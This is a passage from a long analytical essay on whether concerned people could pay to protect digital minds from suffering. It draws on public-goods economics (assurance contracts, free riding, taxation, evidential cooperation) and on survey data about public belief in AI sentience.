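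Paying for protection adds to the concerned group's handicap. Suppose both groups could increase their wealth by 5 percent a year, but the concerned group spends enough on protection to reduce its growth to 4 percent. If they start with equal wealth, the concerned group will have about 38 percent as much as the other after a century, and less than 1 percent as much after five centuries. If the money goes to the rival group, as it would when that group is the host community, the gap will widen even faster.

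The concerned group could respond by expanding as fast as its rivals while there was still territory to claim, and devoting resources to what it valued only afterwards. Instructions to do this would take up very little of a self-copying spacecraft's memory, so they would hardly slow it down. A tiny difference in speed also could not add up forever, because the expansion of the universe puts all but a limited number of galaxies out of reach. Error-correcting codes could help the spacecraft keep its original goals as it copies itself.

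This reply works well for someone who wants to create happy people, since they can come into existence later, but less well for someone who wants to prevent suffering, because a payment made after the race can't help a mind that suffered during it. Some painful methods might be useful because they speed up expansion. Postponement would still protect most created minds if most of them were going to exist after the race, when the winners were using what they had claimed, but it would protect few if the suffering came mainly from the machines and simulations used to win.

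Concerned parties could even grow richer by saving. Forethought notes that people who care about the distant future have a reason to save where others would spend, so their share of the world's wealth may grow. If the buyers in the worked example invested one year's budget of 5,000 at 5 percent for 50 years, they would have about 57,000, enough to protect over 14,000 minds for a year at a price of 4. But the 1,250 minds they could have protected at the start would go without that protection. And if the host community's price also rose by 5 percent a year, the buyers could protect no more minds by waiting.

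Forethought gives two reasons not to rely on altruists growing rich through patient saving. Selfish people and fanatics can be just as patient, and the decisions that settle how people use the universe might be made before slow savers have grown rich.

Linear preferences may also bring an advantage. Forethought expects people who have them to be more willing to take large gambles, such as trading secure resources near Earth for distant ones that aliens might already occupy. Over time they could acquire most resources. This would benefit a concerned party with linear preferences, but also an egoist who wanted endless copies of himself. The amount of protection may therefore depend less on how many people care about suffering than on whether those who do are also patient and willing to take risks.

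### When a few people hold the power

If one ruler owned everything, the concerned parties would have nothing to trade. They could appeal to the ruler's conscience or cause trouble, but a ruler who gave created minds no weight and feared no one would have no reason to protect them.

A sole ruler who cared only a little about created minds might do little to protect them. Forethought uses a formula to calculate how people would spend $100 trillion if they cared mostly about their own comforts and simulations of themselves, but also very slightly about a good that everyone valued, such as new civilisations full of flourishing people. A sole ruler would spend $400 on comforts, the rest on simulations of himself, and nothing on the shared good, because he values a dollar of simulations 5 billion times as much. If 10 billion people owned the money equally and agreed to act together, they would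 spend $99 trillion on the shared good. For each dollar one person gave, every other person would also give a dollar, which would make up for how little each of them cared. A welfare floor for created minds could benefit in the same way only if most people cared about it at least slightly.

Concentrated power can sometimes lead to more spending on shared goods. Suppose each person's selfish wants can be fully satisfied with limited resources. A sole ruler has only his own wants to satisfy before he may spend the rest on what he thinks is right, while ten billion people would have to satisfy all of theirs first. But however large the ruler's surplus is, this helps created minds only if he gives them some moral weight.

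The fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that any of them cares about created minds. If 1 person in 1,000 would pay to protect them, ten rulers picked at random would have about a 1 percent chance of including such a person, and 1,000 rulers would have about a 63 percent chance. Actual rulers wouldn't be a random sample, and people who seize power may be less caring than average.

When ownership is spread out, even a small minority has something to trade. In the example of the 100 galaxies, concerned parties who were certain to own one galaxy could trade its resources for the use of painless methods in all the others, provided those methods were 99 percent as good as the painful ones. If a single ruler took all 100 galaxies and had a 1 percent chance of caring, created minds would have a 99 percent chance of getting no protection.

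Power can also be concentrated among the sellers alone. If many communities run minds, buyers can start with the cheapest and make the communities compete on price. If a single community runs them all, it can hold out for nearly the 10 units per mind that buyers are willing to pay, and the buyers' 5,000 units will protect only slightly more than 500 minds.

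## Would concerned parties leave the bill to each other?

So far the concerned parties in the worked example have acted as a single buyer, willing to pay up to 10 units a year to spare a mind from harm A. Suppose instead that they are 1,000 people who each value sparing the mind at 0.01 units a year, and that the host community charges 4. Together they value it at two and a half times the price, but nobody would pay the whole bill alone, because that would mean spending 4 units on something worth 0.01 to her. If they shared the bill equally, each would pay 0.004 and come out 0.006 ahead. But each would come out 0.01 ahead if the other 999 paid without her.

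This makes sparing the mind a *moral public good*, something that many people want for moral reasons and that benefits all of them whoever pays for it. Sellers of other public goods can sometimes charge for a benefit that non-payers don't get. Forethought gives the example of lighthouses, which harbour fees may once have funded, since only ships that used the harbour got the full benefit of the light. But nobody can charge people for being glad that a distant mind has stopped suffering. A fund could deny non-payers only the satisfaction of having helped, which Forethought counts as a private good.

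Milton Friedman described the problem in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), using poverty as his example. The sight of poverty distressed him, and he benefited equally from its relief whether he or someone else paid. He thought people might all be willing to give if they knew everyone else would. Public pressure could ensure this in a small community, but much less easily in a large, impersonal one.

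The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano named such goods in *Moral public goods* (2020), and he counts animal welfare among them. He imagines a kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles, each noble 10,000 times as rich as a peasant. Each noble cares enough about the peasants to prefer that all the nobles give, but not enough to give alone. One reader calculated that, on Christiano's numbers, the nobles would favour taxing themselves at up to 90 percent. Christiano concludes that coercion is "an active ingredient" when a state feeds the hungry. He was arguing against David Friedman, who had claimed that donations could help the poor just as well as taxes.

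One reader disagreed, arguing that people who really wanted to end poverty would try much harder to coordinate, so their giving must be mostly about seeing themselves, or being seen, as good. If people give to protect created minds for the same reason, some would pay without any agreement, but they might not care much whether their money reduced suffering. Another reader doubted that many people care enough to support a redistributive tax but too little to give anything themselves. Altruism may be spread so unevenly that a few people give a lot and the rest don't want the tax.

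### From nothing to 99 trillion dollars

Forethought shows how much coordination could matter with the formula that the previous section used for comforts and simulations. In full, a person's total value is

√*x* + 0.025*y* + 0.000000000005*g*

where *x* is what she spends on comforts, *y* is what she spends on simulations of herself, and *g* is what everyone together spends on a good they all value. The world has $100 trillion to spend.

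| Who decides | Comforts | Simulations of themselves | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Once she has spent *x* dollars on comforts, another dollar of them adds 1/(2√*x*) to her total. This amount falls as *x* grows, so she turns to simulations after $400. A dollar she gives to the shared good on her own adds only five trillionths, so she gives nothing, whether she owns the whole $100 trillion or only her equal share of $10,000.

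When all 10 billion people act together, each dollar she gives brings $10 billion to the shared good and adds 0.05 to her total, twice as much as a dollar spent on simulations. She therefore spends nothing on simulations. After the first $100, a dollar spent on comforts also adds less than a dollar given, so she keeps $100 and gives $9,900. Ten billion people doing the same give $99 trillion.

By the formula, each person's total rises from 260 to 505. But someone who kept all her money while the others paid would reach 755, so the agreement needs some way to keep everyone paying.

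Spending jumps because people in this model have linear preferences for both simulations and the shared good. If only 4 billion people could act together, a dollar from each would add 0.02 to everyone's total, less than each would get by spending that dollar on simulations, so they would give nothing. The agreement needs at least 5 billion people. Forethought thinks people may well value their own projects only thousands or millions of times as much as shared ones, in which case far smaller groups would be enough.

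### When only a minority cares

Everyone in the model wants the shared good, but a welfare floor for created minds might have few supporters. If only 1 in 1,000 of the model's 10 billion people care about the floor, an agreement among them turns each person's dollar into $10 million for it, compared with $10 billion when everyone takes part. They would give up simulations only if they valued a dollar spent on the floor at least 500 times as much as people in the original model value a dollar spent on the shared good. Even then, they would together own only $100 billion, a thousandth of the world's money.

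The worked example has a similar limit. At a price of 4, at least 400 people must care for their combined value to cover it. If only 300 did, they would together value the mind's relief at 3, and even perfect cooperation would not save the mind.

Forethought notes that small groups can still gain by cooperating among themselves, but they may lose members to other groups. In its example, a nationalist values a benefit to her nation a hundredth as much as her own simulations, and the good that everyone wants a ten-thousandth as much. Her nation has a billion people and the world has 10 billion, so she does ten times better by pooling money with her compatriots than with everyone. Someone who cared only mildly about created minds might likewise put her money into a fund for her religion or country. People who thought suffering mattered most would be more likely to stay in the group protecting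 created minds.

### Contracts that depend on other people

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, separates two reasons why people don't contribute. In his example, a town must build a dike to stop a flood. Someone might stay at home because she thinks too few others will come and her work will be wasted, or because she thinks they will finish the dike without her. The mayor can remove the first reason, but not the second, by promising to start only if enough people volunteer.

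A promise of this kind is an *assurance contract*. In the strictest version, each of the 1,000 concerned parties would pledge 0.004 units per mind, and nobody would pay unless everyone signed. No one could leave the bill to the others, because without her signature the mind would go on suffering. But a single mistake would ruin the deal. If each person signed with a probability of 99.9 percent, all 1,000 would sign only about 37 percent of the time. At 99 percent, they would all sign about once in 23,000 attempts. Tabarrok adds that pessimism can be self-fulfilling. If signing takes even a little effort, someone who expects another person to refuse has no reason to sign, and her own refusal makes the contract fail.

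A contract that needed only 90 percent of the signatures would survive some refusals, but it would bring back the temptation to let others pay. Forethought models 1,000 people who can each pledge $1 to a shared good and who each value a dollar spent on it at one cent. If 900 sign, everyone gets $9 worth of value, and each signer pays $1. But a person's signature matters only if exactly 899 others sign. If more do, she pays for something she would have got anyway. If everyone is equally likely to sign, that probability settles at about 89.5 percent, and the contract succeeds about a third of the time.

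The gains in the worked example are smaller. If 900 people shared the price of 4, each would pay about 0.0044 for something worth 0.01 to her, which is 2.25 times her payment. By the same method, the contract would succeed less than once in a million attempts.

Larger gains make success more likely. With 100 million people who each value a dollar spent on the good at a tenth of a cent, Forethought finds that the contract succeeds 99 percent of the time. If they value it at a thousandth of a cent, the chance of success falls to 0.001 percent, even though success would give each of them $900 worth of value for $1.

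These odds assume that nobody knows who else will sign. If exactly 900 people signed and the other 100 refused, no one would want to switch, since each signer would know that the deal depended on her. But everyone would rather be among the 100, and the contract includes no way to decide who those 100 will be. An organiser could invite only 900 people, but then the contract would again require unanimity.

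### Bonuses and matching funds

Tabarrok's own solution, the *dominant assurance contract*, pays the signers a bonus if too few people sign. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) illustrates it with a good that is worth $100 to each person and costs each $80. A signer gains $20 if the contract succeeds and gets the bonus if it fails. When every signature is necessary, signing is the better choice whatever she expects the others to do.

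The organiser can profit from this. In the worked example, he could charge each of the 1,000 people just under 0.01 per mind, pay the host community 4, and keep almost 6. Tabarrok expects competition between organisers to push the charge down towards 0.004.

But the organiser has to know how much each person cares. Tabarrok also considers people whose valuations are private and spread evenly between zero and some maximum. In a large group, the organiser's most profitable contract requires half of them to sign, and it succeeds only half the time. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* is more pessimistic about how much such contracts could raise. It finds that the organiser's profit grows with the square root of the number of people, so a group 100 times as large would bring in only 10 times as much profit. It also suggests that advanced AI might do better by predicting what people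 value.

Forethought doubts that bonuses solve the main problem. A unanimous contract still fails if one person makes a mistake. With a 90 percent threshold, people are mainly tempted to hope that others will pay, and a bonus paid when the contract fails doesn't reduce that temptation. The expected bonus also has to be small compared with the contributions, or the organiser might as well spend the bonus money on sparing the minds.

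The experimental results are more encouraging. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, offered the bonus only to people who contributed early, and found that it was very effective at getting people to cooperate early and made fundraising more successful. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok presents this work as a challenge to the economist Paul Samuelson, who argued in 1954 that no decentralised pricing system could provide the right amount of a public good. Samuelson thought it was "in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals" about how much she wanted it. Someone raising money for created minds would face the same problem, because a person who cares about them can easily pretend that she doesn't.

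Quadratic funding, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed in 2019, adds matching money to people's gifts. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the gifts, so many small gifts attract far more matching money than one large gift of the same total. If each of the 1,000 people gave 0.000004 units, the project would receive 4 units, enough to pay for one mind. But the donors would give only 0.004 of that, and the matching fund would have to supply the other 3.996. Forethought doesn't see where this money would come from without a government that could tax people.

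### Choosing not to care

Forethought was at first optimistic about voluntary contracts. It expected superintelligent AI to make deals easy to arrange and promises believable. If the AI could also read people's preferences accurately, even a unanimous contract might work, because the organiser would invite exactly those who stood to gain and all of them would sign.

But the same technology might let people change what they value. Someone who expected an invitation could alter herself so that she no longer cared about created minds. The organiser would see that she would now refuse, and so would leave her out, and the others would pay for what she used to want. Everyone who cares about created minds has the same incentive, and if they all acted on it, nobody would be left to pay.

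The organiser could respond by promising in advance to invite everyone who had ever cared, and to cancel the deal if any of them refused. If a contributor then changed her values and refused, the minds she cares about now would lose the deal's protection, so she would have a reason to keep her values. But this works only if the organiser can check people's past values and makes the promise before those values change. Forethought expects organisers and contributors to race to commit first, and suspects the problem may have no solution.

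A person who thinks suffering is a terrible evil may refuse to give up her concern for its victims, even if she expects others to pay, because she would see doing so as a betrayal. People with only a mild concern have less reason to keep it, and in a large group most of the money might have to come from them.

### A proof, and its limits

*Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation* (Saijo and Yamato, 2010) proves that many kinds of voluntary scheme can't give everyone a reason to join. In its model, people first decide whether to join. Those who do then run the scheme and pay for it, but everyone enjoys the result.

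In one of the paper's examples, two people have 3 and 4 units to spend. If both join, the first pays 2 and the second pays 3, which buys 5 units of the public good. If the first stays out, she keeps her money and the second still buys 3 units. The first then scores about 5.2 on the paper's measure of wellbeing, compared with 4.2 if both join. If the first joins, the second also does better by staying out, scoring about 6.1 rather than 5.8.

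The problem gets worse in larger groups. In one version, each person divides a total weight of 1 between her own consumption and the public good, and those who join pay according to how much they value the good. With two people, the smaller contributor prefers to stay out if she puts more than half the weight on her own consumption. With 1,000 people, the smallest contributor stays out if she puts just over 0.01 percent of the weight on her own consumption, so even someone who cared almost entirely about the public good would leave it to the others.

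The proof shows that someone will want to stay out, but the rest may still pay for part of what the whole group would have bought. Furusawa and Konishi (2010), in *Contributing or Free-Riding?*, find that a stable group of contributors always exists in their model, though the result usually falls short of what would be best for everyone.

Saijo and Yamato also assume that people can buy any amount of the public good. Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) note that some equilibria are efficient when people can buy only all of the good or none of it. A deal for created minds would resemble Saijo and Yamato's model if buyers could spare as many minds as they liked. It would be closer to the all-or-nothing case if the host community offered a single welfare floor for all its minds at a fixed price. Concerned parties might therefore find it easier to raise money for one large deal than for many small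 ones.

The proof also requires that anyone can provide the good. Saijo and Yamato grant that a scheme could work if its organiser could cancel it unless everyone joined and could stop people from providing the good another way. A host community might give the organiser this power by agreeing to sell only to a fund that every concerned party had joined. But if any party refused, both the community and the fund would be tempted to make a smaller deal.

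Dixit and Olson (1997) show in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* that even an efficient equilibrium can be fragile. They question Coase's argument, which Tomasik applies to suffering computations, that bargaining leads to efficient results. In their model, people first choose whether to join the bargaining, and only those who join negotiate. In the worked example, 401 people is the smallest group that values a mind's relief at more than 4. If exactly 401 joined, each would know that the deal depended on her. But each would pay almost 0.01 for a net gain of only about 0.000025, while the other 599 would gain the full 0.01 without paying. She might not join if doing so took even a few minutes of her time.

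People in experiments cooperate more than these theories predict. When Hong and Lim (2016) tested Dixit and Olson's game, the results fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory predicted, particularly with more players. Saijo and Yamato report that in earlier experiments where their theory predicted no cooperation, people cooperated, partly out of spite towards those who stayed out. Forethought spent less time on schemes with several rounds, where people can see who has already paid, but thinks one of these might work.

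Social pressure could help too, as Milton Friedman thought. Forethought expects it to work best in communities of a few hundred or a few thousand people, which could include the 1,000 in the worked example if they knew one another. A church or a professional association might raise the money by publishing contributors' names. Forethought is less hopeful about larger groups, and warns that social norms can end up serving arbitrary goals or imposing harsh punishments, and are hard to renegotiate.

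### Paying through taxes

As a remedy, Forethought prefers a government that can tax people and spend the money on shared goods they vote for. A tax prevents free riding because nobody can opt out. It also spreads the cost. If the 1,000 concerned parties lived in a city of 100,000, sparing one mind would cost each resident 0.00004 units a year, a hundredth of what each concerned party would pay if only they shared the bill.

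But the other 99,000 residents would get nothing they wanted. Forethought acknowledges that even in a democracy, a minority may pay taxes for things it doesn't care about while its favourite public goods go unfunded. Under majority rule, 1 percent of voters couldn't pass the tax. They could offer to support other groups' projects in exchange for votes, which would itself be a moral trade if the groups differed in their moral views. Or they could ask the city to tax only those who registered as concerned parties, but then people could avoid paying by not registering.

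If the minds belong to a host community outside the city, the city's government can also leave the bill to other governments. Christiano describes this problem in foreign aid. If people in rich countries cared equally about themselves, their country and the world, each country acting alone might send 10 percent of its redistribution abroad, though everyone would prefer an agreement that they all send 50 percent. One reader objected that countries cooperate on pollution and arms control but seem to cooperate little on foreign aid, though the reader later acknowledged the World Bank and an international target for aid spending.

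Forethought therefore warns against a future with millions of independent communities and no way to make them contribute. The world in which host communities set their own rules could easily be like this. A common authority that could tax every community and pay for improvements could solve the problem, even if it couldn't dictate how each community treats its minds. But the concerned parties would still need enough political support across those communities, including from people who gain from the suffering.

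### Cooperation without contact

Forethought also discusses *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, which needs neither a contract nor a government. The universe, or a larger multiverse, may contain vast numbers of agents who make decisions much as we do but whom we can never affect. The argument assumes evidential decision theory, on which a person should choose the act that is evidence of the best outcome, even if the act doesn't cause that outcome. If she spends a dollar on simulations of herself, that is evidence that similar agents elsewhere will spend on simulations of themselves, which she doesn't care about, whereas spending it on sparing minds is evidence that they will spare minds too. Roughly, each dollar she spends on sparing minds is multiplied by the number of correlated agents who share that moral aim, divided by the number who share her private one. Even a 1 percent correlation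 could be enough if there are enough agents. She has no reason to free ride, since keeping her money would be evidence that the others keep theirs, and even a sole ruler would have a reason to pay. But the argument gives no such reason to someone who follows causal decision theory, and so counts only what her own act brings about. It also gives a host community no reason to spare its minds if the community places no value at all on their welfare.

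## Which minds would nobody pay to protect?

Pooled money and enforceable contracts protect only the minds that somebody wants to spare. Suppose the host community in the worked example also runs a second class of 1,000 minds, the background characters in its games. They suffer harm A too, and sparing each one would cost the community the same 2 units a year. If the concerned parties place no value on sparing these characters, their reservation price is zero and there is no deal.

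If no buyer cares about a class of minds, nobody will pay even 0.01 units to protect it, and that won't change if buyers grow richer. Lower prices and greater wealth help only when buyers already want to protect more minds than they can afford to.

The remedy depends on why nobody is paying to protect a class of minds. People may doubt that these minds can suffer, or accept that they can and not care. Someone may have paid for years and then died, gone bankrupt or changed her values. Or people who would gladly pay may never have heard of the minds.

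### Doubt about whether the mind can suffer

A buyer who is unsure whether a mind suffers has reason to offer less to protect it. Suppose she would pay 10 units to spare a mind that certainly suffers, but thinks there is only a 15 percent chance that this one does. Sparing it is then worth 1.5 units to her, less than the 2 the community needs. She would have to be at least 20 percent sure that it suffers to make a deal possible, or at least 50 percent if checking cost her another 3 units.

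The best evidence on what the public believes about AI sentience comes from the Sentience Institute, a research group that has run the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey in the United States since 2021. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, report on a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults from late 2024. Of these, 17 percent believed that sentient robots or AIs already existed, 45 percent believed they didn't, and 38 percent were not sure. Asked whether such systems were possible at all, 35 percent said yes, 25 percent said no, and the rest were unsure. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, mentions a 2025 wave but gives no results from it.

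These answers concern today's AI, and the 17 percent may be mistaken about it. Still, they suggest that a deal could depend on people who are unsure. Suppose the 1,000 concerned parties, who each value sparing a mind at 0.01 units, were split in the same way on whether the game characters suffer. The 170 who believed a character suffered would together value its relief at 1.7 units, which is too little for a deal. If the 380 who were unsure each thought there was a one in five chance that it suffered, they would add 0.76 units, bringing the total to 2.46, just enough for a deal.

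Belief in digital minds may become more common once they exist. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 people in February and March 2025, including digital minds researchers, AI experts, philosophers and professional forecasters. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that someone would create one by 2030, 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100. Assuming the first one arrived by 2040, the median respondent expected 60 percent of citizens to believe in digital minds ten years later.

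The same experts thought the public would badly underestimate how much was at stake. Caviola and Saad asked them how accurately the typical citizen would judge digital minds' total capacity to be benefited or harmed, on a scale from 1 (a strong underestimate) to 7 (a strong overestimate), and the median answer was 2. The experts' reasons included that people are bad at adding up harm to large numbers of individuals, and that a mind without a body is easy to see as a tool.

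These forecasts call for caution for two reasons. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through groups that study digital minds, and they acknowledge that their sample probably contains too many people who think such minds are likely or important. They also told respondents to consider only minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. So even if 60 percent of citizens came to believe in digital minds of that kind, many might still deny that a much simpler mind could feel anything.

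People will probably doubt some classes of minds more than others, because they judge minds partly by how they look and behave. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 Americans to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, using a picture and a short description of each. Participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. Jennie, a robotic puppy with lifelike movements and facial expressions, scored highest of the AIs but still far below an ant. A host community that wanted no interference could therefore give its minds a form that nobody would sympathise with.

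It could also train them to deny that they feel anything. Caviola and Saad's experts noted that companies might do this to avoid regulation or public discomfort, and that some digital minds might never get the chance to say what they experience. The experts' median estimate was that 11.5 percent of digital minds would systematically and falsely deny having experiences. The mean was 23 percent because a few experts expected far more.

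People may also prefer not to know whether the AI systems they use are digital minds. Some of the experts expected that citizens who thought digital minds would deserve rights, but who benefited from AI systems, would conclude that those systems were not digital minds. Forethought describes a similar temptation in moral reasoning generally. People might choose not to learn whether something is wrong if believing it was wrong would lead them to act against their own interests. In that case, better tests for suffering would help created minds only if the people who could pay wanted to see the results.

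### Belief without concern

Someone can accept that a mind suffers and still be unwilling to spend anything on it. Ladak and colleagues asked separately how wrong it would be to harm each entity and how much moral concern it deserved. On a combined scale from 0 to 100, a rock scored about 12 and an adult human 95. The AIs ranged from 18 for the Roomba, a robotic vacuum cleaner, to 36 for Jennie. All of them scored below an ant, a river and a corporation.

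These scores were low partly because participants doubted that the AIs could feel. Ladak and colleagues found that, among the AIs, a perceived capacity for pleasure and pain predicted moral concern more than twice as strongly as a perceived ability to plan and exercise self-control. Cicero, a program that Meta built to play the strategy game Diplomacy, scored highest on planning and self-control but received less moral concern than the chatbots. Convincing evidence of suffering might therefore win a mind more concern than a display of intelligence would. But the river's score suggests that people also care about things for reasons unrelated to what those things feel.

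The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and this may have lowered the scores somewhat. Pauketat and colleagues gave the AIMS survey to 1,510 Prolific users and to the nationally representative sample. The Prolific users averaged 2.51 on an index of moral concern for AI, compared with 2.94 in the representative sample. Differences in age, politics and experience with AI explained very little of the gap.

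Concern also varies with the kind of digital mind. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) analyzed 3,500 responses from the 2021 and 2023 waves of AIMS, which covered 11 types of AI. People felt most concern for digital copies of human brains and for human-like robots, followed by digital copies of animal brains and animal-like robots. They felt least concern for AI characters in video games, which closely resemble the minds Ziesche and Yampolskiy considered, the inhabitants of somebody's private simulated universe. If willingness to pay followed the same order, people would be much more willing to pay to protect a copied human than one of these inhabitants.

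Forethought raises a similar worry about people who pool their money for moral ends. If only humans took part, they might especially value the wellbeing of human-like minds and pay for societies of happy humans, even if other kinds of mind could get more joy or freedom from the same resources. Forethought is discussing creating happy minds, but the same preference could determine which suffering minds people chose to spare. Forethought thinks the problem would be less serious for evidential cooperation with distant agents, since these could include aliens with very different biologies and histories, and the goals they all shared might be less tied to the human form.

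People who say in a survey that they support protecting a mind may not pay to protect it. The median forecast in Caviola and Saad's survey was that, ten years after the first digital mind appeared, half of all citizens would support basic protection from harm for digital minds and 30 percent would support civil rights such as self-ownership. Suppose half of the 1,000 concerned parties supported protection for the game characters. If each of these 500 would pay up to 0.01 units, they could together offer 5, enough to meet a price of 4. If only one in ten would pay that much and the rest nothing, they could offer only 0.5, and the characters would go on suffering.

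Support for a ban on sentient AI also doesn't show that people would pay to protect it. In the 2024 AIMS sample, 66 percent favoured banning its development, up from 58 percent in 2021. Some may have wanted to prevent suffering, but others may have been afraid, since respondents also saw a high degree of risk in advanced AI. A ban might cost most of its supporters nothing directly, and it would not bind a host community that set its own laws.

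### How far do animals resemble created minds?

Farmed animals show that a very large class of minds can go almost unprotected even when most people would agree that it can suffer. Caviola and Saad's experts compared created minds to farmed animals, noting that people sometimes condemn factory farm conditions but keep eating what the farms produce. In the representative AIMS sample, 90 percent of people described themselves as meat-eaters and 0.5 percent as vegans. Forethought points out that factory farming did not exist in 1900, and that people now kill about 200 million chickens a day, or 73 billion a year.

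Legal protection doesn't depend on how numerous an animal is, either. In the United States, the Humane Methods of Slaughter Act requires slaughterhouses to stun cattle, pigs and sheep before killing them. The government does not apply it to fish or to chickens, which make up the great majority of the land animals Americans eat. Ants had the lowest moral standing of the five animals in the study by Ladak and colleagues, though they vastly outnumber cats and chimpanzees, which were also in the study. If created minds followed this pattern, a few human-like minds would get most of the protection and the most numerous minds would get the least.

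Part of the explanation may be that animals cannot campaign. Forethought argues that societies became less cruel to many groups of people because those groups protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens can do none of this, and neither could a digital mind whose makers had designed it never to complain.

Unlike animals, other digital minds could speak for themselves. Caviola and Saad asked how likely it was that, ten years after the first digital mind, at least 10,000 of them would consistently claim, unprompted, to have good or bad experiences. The median answer was 88 percent, compared with 80 percent for demands for legal protection and 70 percent for demands for civil rights. Some experts thought such appeals would make people more sympathetic to digital minds than they are to animals. But the median forecast was also that, within five years of the first digital mind, digital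 minds would collectively have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. If each had the capacity of one human, 10,000 outspoken minds would be only one in every 100,000. People might grant what these minds asked for without extending it to the silent ones.

A digital mind's speech would also be weaker evidence of experience than a person's. A chicken's behaviour is some evidence of pain partly because its nervous system and evolutionary history have much in common with ours. A digital mind may share neither with us, and some people hold that only living things can have experiences.

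In another respect, created minds might be easier to help than farm animals. A farmer cannot easily raise a hen that grows just as much meat but cannot suffer. If there were a cheap way to use a digital mind without causing it pain, even very weak concern might be enough to protect it.

### When the buyer disappears

Purchased protection lasts only as long as the payments do. If the concerned parties pay 4 units per mind each year and then stop, the host community has no reason to keep using the more expensive painless method, and the minds return to the default. Even a short gap could matter a great deal, because a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human one would live through about 83 years in one month without payment.

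A buyer can leave an endowment to pay for protection after their death. At a return of 5 percent, a fund of 80,000 units would yield 4,000 a year, enough to protect 1,000 minds at 4 units each. But the fund would protect only half the minds if their population doubled, or if returns fell to 2.5 percent and stayed there. The people who run the fund might also come to value something else.

Forethought expects values to diverge much further in future than they have so far. It compares moral reflection to walking. People who start from the same spot and walk 10 metres in any direction are still close together, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart. Future people might reflect for far longer, with different AI advisers, and some might alter their own minds along the way. Two people who now agree that created minds matter could come to disagree about which ones do, and one or both might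 stop paying to protect a class of minds that they once both paid to protect.

Outside pressure can change values too. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the American government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Forethought cites this case to show that people often adopt the moral views of powerful neighbours. A community that protected strange digital minds might likewise stop if its trading partners found the practice embarrassing.

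Minds are safer with several independent buyers than with one. If each buyer has a 2 percent chance of disappearing in any year, a single buyer has about a 36 percent chance of lasting 50 years, while the chance that at least one of three lasts that long is about 74 percent. Human-like minds would probably have many potential buyers, but a simpler or stranger class of minds might have only one. Three buyers would still provide little security if they all cared for the same reason, such as a scientific theory of suffering that later proved wrong.

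### Minds that nobody knows about

A concerned party cannot make an offer for a mind she has never heard of. Most of the experts in Caviola and Saad's survey expected companies to lead the creation of digital minds in the first decade, mainly in the United States and China, but some suggested it might also happen at sea, in space or in countries where companies had outsourced the work. Most thought that only a small share of digital minds' welfare would come before their release to users, though a few thought that intense suffering during training might outweigh much of what came later. A mind that existed only during training might never have contact with anyone outside the company.

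The makers may not know that they have created a mind. The experts disagreed about whether people would create digital minds on purpose or as by-products of other work. A community could build a program to forecast the weather without realising that some process inside it was capable of distress. Even with nothing to hide, the community could not tell anyone willing to pay to protect the mind that it existed.

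A concerned party could respond with a standing offer to pay any community that disclosed a certain kind of mind and kept it above the welfare floor. The payment would also have to cover what the community lost through disclosure. Suppose a community would lose trade secrets worth 9 units per mind by revealing how it used the minds, and removing harm A would cost it another 2. It would need at least 11 units per mind, but the concerned parties would pay only 10. Trade would fail even though they cared about the minds, could afford the price and had correctly guessed that the minds existed.

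### Bidding for punishment

Unlike the indifferent opponents of the trade discussed so far, some people might want certain minds to suffer. Forethought mentions sadism as a goal that many people could come to share, and suggests that people might jointly pay to punish wrongdoers excessively. For example, a community might run digital copies of people who had committed terrible crimes and keep them in pain for centuries. If the community wanted this, a payment would be unlikely to dissuade it. But outsiders could also fund the punishment, in which case they would be bidding against the concerned parties.

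Suppose these outsiders, the punishers, would pay up to 7 units per mind each year to keep harm A in place. Sparing a mind would then cost the community that 7 plus the 2 it spends on removing the harm, so it would ask for at least 9. The concerned parties would pay up to 10, so a deal is still possible. But at a price of 9, their budget of 5,000 protects 555 minds, whereas at a price of 4 it would have protected all 1,000. The punishers pay for the other 445 to go on suffering. The community gains 7,000 units a year from the two groups, compared with 2,000 when it sold relief at a price of 4 and the concerned parties had no rival bidders.

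If the punishers could pay more than 8 units per mind, they would outbid the concerned parties for every mind. No single person would need to want this very much. A thousand people who each valued a wrongdoer's pain at 0.009 units could together offer 9, if they could collect the money. Like the concerned parties, each would be tempted to let the others pay. A government could solve this problem with a tax for either side, depending on how people voted.

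The two sides might still find a compromise. Someone who believes a murderer deserves 20 years of pain may see little point in the thousandth year, and might accept a small payment to end the punishment there. Someone who mainly wants the wrongdoer confined or publicly condemned might be satisfied with a painless sentence, which would be a hybrid good. Neither compromise would work for someone who thinks more pain is always better.

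Forethought doesn't expect harmful shared goals to outweigh good ones, because it thinks most people's values are not directly opposed. That seems reasonable for the wellbeing of ordinary people. It is less reassuring about the minds that punishers would choose, because few people would want to pay to spare a copy of a mass murderer, and those who did might be ashamed to say so.

### Could a few buyers cover every class?

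A small group that cares about many kinds of minds might fill most of these gaps. People with a suffering-focused view could do this, because many of them would care about a game character's pain as much as a copied human's. They could leave the popular minds to others and spend their money where nobody else would. With 5,000 units a year and a price of 4 units per character, they could spare all 1,000 of the game characters that others ignored and have 1,000 units left. But if others knew that this group would protect any minds they abandoned, they might stop paying for the human-like minds too.

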